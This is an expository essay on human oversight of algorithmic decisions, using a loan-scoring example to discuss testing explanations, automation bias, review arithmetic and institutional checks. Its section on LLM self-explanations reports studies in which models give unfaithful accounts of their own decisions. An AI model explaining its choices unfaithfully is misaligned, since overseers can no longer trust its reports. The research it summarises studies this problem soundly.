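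One problem with policies that require human oversight is that people seem unable to do what the policies ask. Experiments have repeatedly found that reviewers follow wrong outputs and override right ones. Institutions also often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, yet then rely on the staff to catch its mistakes. Working conditions make matters worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to a notice from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

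This leads to the other flaw, which is that a policy relying on oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm. In the 2016 Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That safeguard depends on the judge's independent judgement, but Sterz and colleagues note that seeing a high score can itself make a judge more likely to consider a defendant dangerous. In Detroit, a false facial-recognition match led police to arrest the wrong man, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work.

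If Green is right, a rule requiring oversight can be worse than no rule, because without the rule an agency that wanted to use a doubtful algorithm would have to defend the algorithm itself.

Green therefore wants to move the main safeguard from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, considering how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also need evidence that the proposed human oversight works, if necessary from experiments that test people and the algorithm together. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

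The proposal shifts the burden of proof to the institution. The lender would have to test its officers before launch. It might give them 100 refused files, 20 of them with a false late payment, and count how many of these errors they find and how many correct records they question. Green writes about governments, and a private bank has no voters to ask for approval, but a regulator could still require the test.

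Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that overseers have caught errors in some studies. They also point to designs that give people a more manageable job. In one, which uses a method called conformal prediction, the software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, requiring people to choose from the set made the combined decisions more accurate. This evidence is a good answer to anyone who thinks oversight never works, but a weaker one to Green, who asks institutions to produce this sort of evidence for their own case.

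Laux accepts much of the proposal but sees a difficulty with the evidence. Deaths and injuries are fairly uncontroversial measures of safety, but to test whether overseers protect fundamental rights, people have to agree on what a good outcome is. A written justification may suggest more certainty than anyone has. The lender's test works because everybody agrees that a false late payment is an error. People don't similarly agree on whether ten points is a fair penalty for someone who paid late while ill, so the lender would have to justify that penalty with an argument rather than more testing.

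### Institutionalised distrust

Laux also proposes that institutions plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory, particularly the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and divided powers. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve principles into six.

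The principle of justification requires institutions to show that their overseers are competent, preferably through tests. Periodical mandates rotate outside auditors, who might otherwise be lenient with a client to get repeat business. Collective decisions guard against one person's bad motives, and limited competence restricts each oversight body's authority so that none gathers too much power. Justiciability and accountability let people appeal, and possibly sue overseers who fail negligently or deliberately. Under the transparency principle, institutions publish how oversight works, how well overseers perform and how much they themselves rely on AI.

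Laux expects these principles to help more reliably with incentives than with competence, and some of them conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how a system works. Groups can pool knowledge, but they can also amplify their members' errors. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Laux thinks two is almost always too few for pooling judgements, and he would add a third person if the aim is better judgement. The hiring case suggests that each added overseer gives the others someone to leave the problem to, so a group of three also needs a rule on how it votes and who acts on the result.

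One objection is that second-degree overseers are people too, with the weaknesses that Green describes. Laux suspects that an untrained reviewer who must choose between the software's answer and the first overseer's may be especially prone to side with the software. The expected benefits of the six principles have also not yet been tested in AI oversight. Laux defends the approach by saying that distrust is meant to prevent the worst outcomes and improve overseers' performance, and that no arrangement will remove every risk.

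The two proposals differ most when good evidence about overseers is missing. Green would not let the agency go ahead, while Laux would add checks on the overseers. For a loan formula, it seems reasonable to require evidence about how overseers handle errors that people can identify, such as false records, and to rely on appeals and outside review for disputes about fairness.

### Choosing where to put people

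The volume of decisions often rules out putting a person in the loop. Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a day and has ten officers who each spend eight hours reviewing them. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per application. That is enough time to read the screen but not to call the bank about a late payment.

The officers could instead review a selection of cases, which Sterz and colleagues list among the measures that can improve an overseer's knowledge. An obvious choice is scores close to the pass mark, but the lender has to decide how close. One false late payment lowers a score by ten points, so to find everyone refused because of a single such error, officers need to review all refusals with a late payment and a score of 40 or more. If there are 300 of these a day, officers have 16 minutes for each. An applicant with two false late payments might score below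 40, so the lender would need another way to find such cases, such as a review on request.

Whatever the volume of decisions, their speed also limits where people can oversee them. A loan refusal can wait until tomorrow, but a shop needs to know within seconds whether a card payment has gone through. People can set the fraud threshold beforehand and review complaints afterwards, but they can't usefully approve each payment. Even where a person could step in, it may be unclear whether the person or the system should have the final say. Laux notes that Airbus built flight systems that can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots override the automation.

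When a decision is easy to reverse, the lender can rely more on second-degree oversight. It can approve a wrongly refused loan a week later, although by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. Recovering money from a loan paid out by mistake is harder, so the lender has more reason to check large approvals beforehand. Reversal also depends on someone finding the error, so even a generous review procedure will correct few refusals if few refused applicants complain.

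Finally, some errors show up only across many cases. Suppose the formula becomes less accurate, and 6% of borrowers default where the lender expected 4%. An officer who handled 50 of these loans would expect two defaults and see about three, which could easily be chance. Across 1,000 loans, the lender would expect 40 and see about 60, which is more than three standard deviations too many if defaults are independent. Differences in refusal rates between groups are also hard to see in single cases, so adding officers to review individual decisions will do little to reveal them. By contrast, the applicant's false late payment barely changes the lender's totals, so someone has to look at the file to find it.

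## Developers: checking that explanations match the model

An officer reading the applicant's file reads that the late payment lowered the score by eight points relative to the average applicant. The officer can ask the bank whether the payment was really late, but can't tell whether the eight-point figure is right, because the developer's software calculated it. The same figure may go into the applicant's letter and the records an auditor examines. If the software is wrong, the officer, applicant and auditor all get the same wrong figure, so comparing their copies won't expose the error.

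Anyone can check an explanation of the loan formula by redoing the sum, but with a complex model, usually only the developer has the model, the training data and the explanation software together. Everyone who oversees the model later therefore depends on the developer's tests.

### What developers use explanations for

Developers mostly want explanations to help with their own work. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use served the engineers who built the models, while few reached the people the models affected. Data scientists who did not yet have explanation tools hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data.

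One company in the study was building software to read drivers' faces. Its detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, since people raise their cheeks when they smile. The mouth was a spurious cue, meaning one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developer wants to detect. Accuracy testing can easily miss such a cue, because the same coincidence usually appears in the test data.

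Another firm, which explained credit models for lenders, had risk analysts review the explanations before launch to see whether the model used the factors a person would use. Such a review can catch a model that relies on something absurd. But organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and that judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation matches the model. If a model relies on a spurious cue, experts will find a false explanation that lists income and debt more convincing than the correct one.

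Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well data scientists use these tools. They altered the data for a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, then watched 11 data scientists explore it. Among other changes, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. One participant saw the spike, couldn't say what caused it, and decided that it made sense. Only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems built into the exercise, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

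In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs looked the most important. This group was less confident in the model than those who saw the true charts, but rated it about as ready for deployment.

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, practitioners described how they settle such disagreements. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

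### Fidelity: does changing the input change the output?

The basic fidelity test is to change the input given as the reason in an explanation, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. Removing the applicant's late payment raises the score from 44 to 54, so the late payment did affect the result. An explanation based on a short time in the current job would fail, because the formula doesn't use employment. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives a very similar example of an unfaithful explanation.

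A test on one file is weak evidence, so the developer should repeat it on many. The developer could take 1,000 refused files and, in each, change the input that the explanation ranks first, then change a randomly chosen input by a comparable amount. If changing the top-ranked inputs doesn't move the scores further than changing the random ones, the explanations have failed the test.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of inputs that are each enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who has a late payment or owes more than 6,000 euros. The applicant has a late payment and owes 7,000 euros. Removing either problem alone would not change the refusal, so neither would appear to matter. The developer also has to change the inputs together.

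The altered file may also describe a person who could not exist. If the developer sets income to zero but leaves a large mortgage in place, the model was probably never trained on such an applicant, so its output is a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Developers can avoid this by comparing pairs of real files that differ in only one or two inputs, if there are enough such pairs.

Krishna and colleagues describe two other tests. One removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. The tester must be able to retrain the model, and the new model may rely on related inputs instead, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the original model ignored the removed ones. The other test compares the explanation with the model's true weights, which nobody has for most complex models. The developer can still use it as a first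 check by running the explanation software on the loan formula, where it should return −6, −4 and −8. Software that gets these weights wrong can't be trusted on a more complex model, although getting them right doesn't show that it works on one.

### Stability: does the explanation stay the same?

An explanation should stay nearly the same when nothing important has changed. The developer tests this by running the software several times on one file, then on copies with tiny differences, such as ten euros more income.

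Many explanation methods rely on random samples, so repeated runs can give different results. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a SHAP estimate that identifies different inputs as important when run with two different random seeds. Another popular method, LIME, makes randomly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The credit firm in the study by Bhatt and colleagues found that LIME's explanations were often unexpected. Other research traced LIME's fragility to the random copies, including how many it makes and how close they are to the original case.

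The developer can measure this with the Jaccard index, as Dehghani (2025) does in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*. The index divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If two runs each name five important inputs and share three of them, the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. At that level, the reasons in an applicant's letter would depend partly on chance. More samples usually make the lists more consistent but require more computing time. If the order of two inputs still keeps changing, the lender shouldn't tell the applicant that one mattered more than the other.

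A developer who tests an explanation by making small changes to the file also has to check whether the model's score changed. If late payments counted only above 6,000 euros of debt, someone with a late payment whose debt rose from 5,990 to 6,010 euros would lose ten points for the late payment, and the explanation should change too. Any fault would be in the rule. An explanation that changes while the score stays the same is more suspicious.

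Stability can't replace fidelity, since software that blamed income for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

### Agreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what counts as disagreement between explanations. They look at which inputs come top, in what order, and whether each counts for or against the person. Nearly all said they don't compare the size of the share each method gives an input, because each method uses its own scale. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one counting a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other counting it against.

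This kind of conflict can arise in the running example even when the method stays the same. The shares so far came from comparing the applicant with the average applicant. Suppose the developer instead compares the applicant with an approved applicant who earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has no late payments. That person's score is 20 + 60 − 20 = 60.

| Input | Share against the average applicant (score 62) | Share against the approved applicant (score 60) |
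|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | 1.5 × (32 − 40) = −12 |
| Debt | −4 | −2 × (7 − 10) = +6 |
| Late payments | −8 | −10 × (1 − 0) = −10 |
| Total | −18 | −16 |

Income has replaced the late payment as the main reason. Debt has changed sign, because the refused applicant owes less than the approved one.

Krishna and colleagues propose six measures of agreement, each of which equals 1 when two explanations match fully. These are the results for the two columns above, counting all three inputs:

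| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
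| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of inputs in the same order | 2/3 |

A developer could report perfect agreement by using only the first measure or no agreement by using only the fourth, so the choice of measure should depend on what the lender will tell people. If letters list reasons in order of importance, the developer should use rank agreement.

Both columns are correct. Each adds up to the exact difference between two scores and stays the same when the developer reruns the calculation. The first explains why the applicant scored below average, and the second explains why the applicant scored below one particular person. A disagreement between explanations is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that either is false.

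Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on real data. The methods disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs than on COMPAS data with seven, perhaps because more inputs can be ordered in more ways. Disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network than for logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. Some pairs of methods consistently agreed, while others consistently disagreed. If a developer picks two closely related methods, their agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that the explanations match the model.

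*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way of training models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This may make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so developers still have to run the fidelity test.

### Recording the reference applicant

Which column people see affects what they do. An officer who saw the first column would start by checking the late payment, while one who saw the second might start with the payslips. An applicant who read that debt counted in their favour might conclude that repaying some of it wouldn't help, even though repaying 3,000 euros would still bring the score to 50.

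The developer therefore has to record the reference applicant and justify the choice. The average applicant is suitable for explaining how this application differs from the usual one. A group of applicants who only just passed may be better for explaining the refusal, since they show what was enough for approval. A single approved applicant is harder to justify, because choosing a different one could change the main reason given, and a developer could do this deliberately to hide an awkward reason.

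*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific such a record can be. To calculate SHAP values for financial predictions, the researchers condensed each dataset into five typical cases for comparison, added the inputs in four random orders, and explained 250 cases per dataset. These details let someone else repeat the calculation and test whether other choices would change the result. The lender's record should also give the date of the reference data, because the average applicant changes over time, and note any refusals whose main reason changes under another reasonable reference.

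### Explanations that language models write about themselves

A lender might use a large language model to judge applications and ask it to explain its answers. The explanations would be easy to read but might not describe what produced the answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its predictions, without access to information about that process. The same model can also give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, which complicates any test of its explanations.

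The basic fidelity test still works. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds one detail to a prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the detail. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model classifies this as generous. The test then adds that Jordan did so "secretly". If the decision changes but the explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation is unfaithful.

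In tests on financial data, models' explanations have matched their behaviour poorly. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small open models whether each input, such as a loan's interest rate, would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. They compared the answers with the direction shown by SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57% depending on the model and prompt, when guessing would give 33%. The models seem to have based their answers on the inputs' names rather than on how they used the inputs. However, the questions were about each input in general, not one person's result, and SHAP values are themselves estimates. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' explanations often failed to match SHAP values on real loan records, and recommends treating the explanations as claims to be checked.

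Larger models do better on a more direct test. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their own answer, and then classify the edited text. If the answer didn't change, the edit didn't correctly explain what the answer depended on. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its key reasons first produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people had marked as relevant. But those edits changed the answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

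Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for these explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models saw the answer to the first case and had to predict the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

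gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which an explanation reduces prediction errors. If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, errors would fall from 30% to 21%, a gain of 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

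Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models read them and then wrongly predicted the decision in the second case. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. Among the largest commercial models, explanations didn't clearly improve with model size.

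These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tests measure different things. An explanation can also improve predictions on average and still be false in a particular case, and a refused applicant needs the reason for their own case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because conclusions vary with the task and the model. For now, it seems safer for the lender to calculate the reasons from the formula and use a language model only to word the letter. The developer can then check the letter against the shares, including their order and signs.

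### When developers oversee software agents

Developers act as overseers when they use software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, to write code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 16 used agents several times a week.

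The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Most of the checking they described came afterwards, when they compared versions of the code, ran tests or had another model review the result. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

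Developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and each correction could bring changes elsewhere that they also had to check. They took four shortcuts. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it "looked legit", and shipped it. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

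Each shortcut could hide a fault in the loan software. If an agent writes both the code that calculates the shares and the tests for it, and assumes the wrong reference applicant in both, all the tests would pass. A person would catch the mistake by working out the shares by hand, as −6, −4 and −8, and putting those numbers in the test. A second agent's agreement is weaker evidence, because that agent may make the same assumption.

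The study records what developers say they do, but didn't measure how many errors their shortcuts miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. That is reasonable for a prototype, but if the code produces the reasons in refusal letters, the lender should decide in advance which parts someone has to read in full.

### Models simple enough to read

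Most of these tests would be unnecessary with the readable models that Rudin recommends, because no second program could misreport the reasons.

The experiment by Kaur and colleagues gives this view some support. One of their two models was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at each curve on its own. It had an accuracy of 0.907, against 0.904 for the other, a more complex model explained with SHAP. Participants who used the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately and found the task less demanding.

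A more complicated model doesn't necessarily predict loan repayment well either. The best language model tested by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues scored 0.67 at telling repaid loans from others, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model wasn't trained on the loan data, so this result doesn't show what a tailored system could do. But a score of 0.67 would be a weak reason to give up a formula that anyone can check.

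The usual objections to relying on readable models are that they may be less accurate, which Rudin disputes, and that for some tasks they may not exist. Unlike a loan file, a photograph contains only pixels, and no one can write a readable rule that recognises a yawn from the brightness of each pixel.

The company that was reading drivers' faces has a partial solution. It used complex models to detect separate signs, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and a simple model to combine them into a judgement about drowsiness. People can then see how much each sign counted, although they still have to test whether the yawn detector detects yawns. A lender could do the same with scanned payslips, using a complex model to read the income figure and the formula to calculate the score.

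Readable models also have limits. Some of the people who missed the planted faults were using the readable model, and showing people more of a model can sometimes make them worse at noticing its mistakes. The loan formula is completely readable, but the main reason for the same refusal still changes with the choice of reference applicant. Because the formula is readable, the developer can show where the difference comes from.

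A lender might find that a complex model is right in 9,070 of 10,000 past cases and a readable one in 9,040. The developer would have to show that this 30-case advantage persists on new data and justifies the work of retesting the complex model's explanations every time the model changes.

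## Domain experts: reviewing individual outputs

The refused applicant's file still goes to a loan officer, however thoroughly the developer has tested the explanation software. The officer has a few minutes to decide whether a score of 44 is right for this person. Doctors, caseworkers and recruiters do similar work with diagnoses, risk ratings and rankings. These experts can catch errors that no test of the software would find, because they have information about the case that the system lacks.

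A review has four steps. The officer reads the file and forms a view, perhaps that someone who earns 32,000 euros and owes 7,000 could afford this loan. The officer then compares that view with the output, a refusal. Because they conflict, the officer turns to the explanation, finds that the late payment lowered the applicant's score by eight points relative to the average, and calls the bank that reported it. Finally, the officer lets the refusal stand or overrides it, which at this lender means referring the case to the credit manager.

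The explanation points the officer to the late payment but can't show that the record is false, because the formula deducts ten points whether or not the record is correct. It also leaves out facts the formula ignores, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the officer will find only by reading the file.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of AI in psychological practice, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. An officer makes a commission error by confirming the refusal despite a bank letter in the file saying the payment arrived on time,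 and an omission error by overlooking a forged payslip because the screen shows no warning.

The bias can be very strong, even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop may well be smaller in a hospital, because the researchers had made up the suggestions and a real tool that started out perfect and then failed in 30% of cases would be unusual.

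Other work shows when people are most likely to accept an error. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, junior trainees and non-specialists accept wrong outputs more often, and people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting them took extra effort. A lender whose officers can confirm a refusal with one click, but have to fill in a form to refer it, is likely to let more mistaken refusals through.

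People also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a large language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. The physicians who could use it missed most of this potential benefit, either because they distrusted the model or because they didn't know how to get useful answers from it.

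Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in everyday work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, tested whether a classifier could tell notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The classifier did hardly better than chance, so the physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the test compared notes in general and doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

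### The arithmetic of review

An officer can leave wrong decisions in place and also overturn right ones, so a review can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which is 32, and leaves 48. The same reviewer overturns 5% of the 920 right decisions, which adds 46 new errors. The review has raised the total from 80 errors to 94.

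Overturning 5% of right decisions sounds careful, but there are 11.5 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × wrong decisions > overturn rate × right decisions

With an overturn rate of 5%, the reviewer has to correct more than 46 of the 80 errors, or 57.5%, to help at all.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
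|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 5% | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| Catches 57.5%, overturns 5% | 46 | 46 | 80 |
| Catches 70%, overturns 5% | 56 | 46 | 70 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 2% | 32 | 18 | 66 |

In this example, the lender gains more by getting the reviewer to leave good decisions alone than by raising the catch rate from 40% to 70%.

A more accurate system is harder to improve by review. If it got only 20 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrected all 20 but overturned 5% of the other 980 would add 49 errors and leave the lender worse off. A lender that improves its formula but keeps the same review procedure could therefore make a useful check harmful without noticing.

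*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, likewise concludes that a test has to measure both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone. If the lender counted only corrections, it would credit the reviewer with 32 and miss the 46.

Some errors may matter more than others, although the comparison so far has counted them equally. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals. The reviewer then prevents 32 wrongful refusals and creates 46 wrongful approvals. A lender that considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful approval would count 64 points of harm prevented against 46 created, and keep the review. Somebody has to choose that weight, preferably before seeing the results.

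The calculation also works only when it is known which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a reviewer was biased requires knowing the correct outcome. The lender can find out whether a late payment was recorded in error, but never whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Whether people and systems do better together

The largest collection of evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep updating. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. It expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone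 (g = −0.35).

This confirms what Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its figures were 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies. The newer one includes only generative AI, while the older one covers mostly predictive systems and is therefore the better guide to a loan score. The older one found a somewhat larger loss, −0.27, when people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

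The 2024 results depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. If so, the lender should first find out how well its officers judge applications without the score.

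The analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. Those gains don't necessarily show that explanations help people find the system's mistakes. When a system is better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that doesn't help them find mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that such comparisons between studies can't establish causes, and their own checks of the agents' work were small.

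Evidence from real decisions is much scarcer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk assessment's recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail, the money a defendant must deposit to be released before trial.

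### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it makes wrong outputs easier to recognise. Results from studies in medicine are mostly disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding an image that highlighted the areas behind the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

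Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on models that made systematic errors, which models can learn from their data. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, for example, how a model may learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They assessed two patients unaided, then six with a model's rating, and the model was biased for three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which the University of Michigan identifies as a heatmap laid over the image.

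| Help given | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That result is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one, but even at the top of the range, the clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than without it. The newer findings on neurosurgeons are consistent with this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise states that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

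Studies of other tasks have had better results, perhaps because the explanations saved reviewers more work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other settings. A heatmap shows a doctor which part of the lung influenced the model, but the doctor still has to do the hard work of interpreting that part of the X-ray. By contrast, if the explanation is "One late payment, reported by the applicant's bank on 3 March", the officer can check it with a phone call. This suggests judging an explanation by whether it gives the reviewer something they can check in the time available.

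### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Reviewers are also supposed to notice unfair outputs, and some designers have written explanations to help them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's advice. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% of the time with them, not a significant difference. Any improvement in fairness therefore didn't come from people disagreeing with the AI more often overall.

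The largest experiment on this question is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. To give the professionals real outcomes to predict, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much to repay of a loan that had tripled. Acting as employers or lenders, the professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose did well at the sums or repaid more.

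A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic counted, so users of the generic model could see a man's gender marked with two plus signs and a woman's with two minus signs. The researchers also told these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

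The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

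Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory part of the advice still affected the results, which shows that a system can do harm even when users often disregard it. The payments may explain some of this, because they rewarded participants for picking the best performer, not for treating people equally. In follow-up interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

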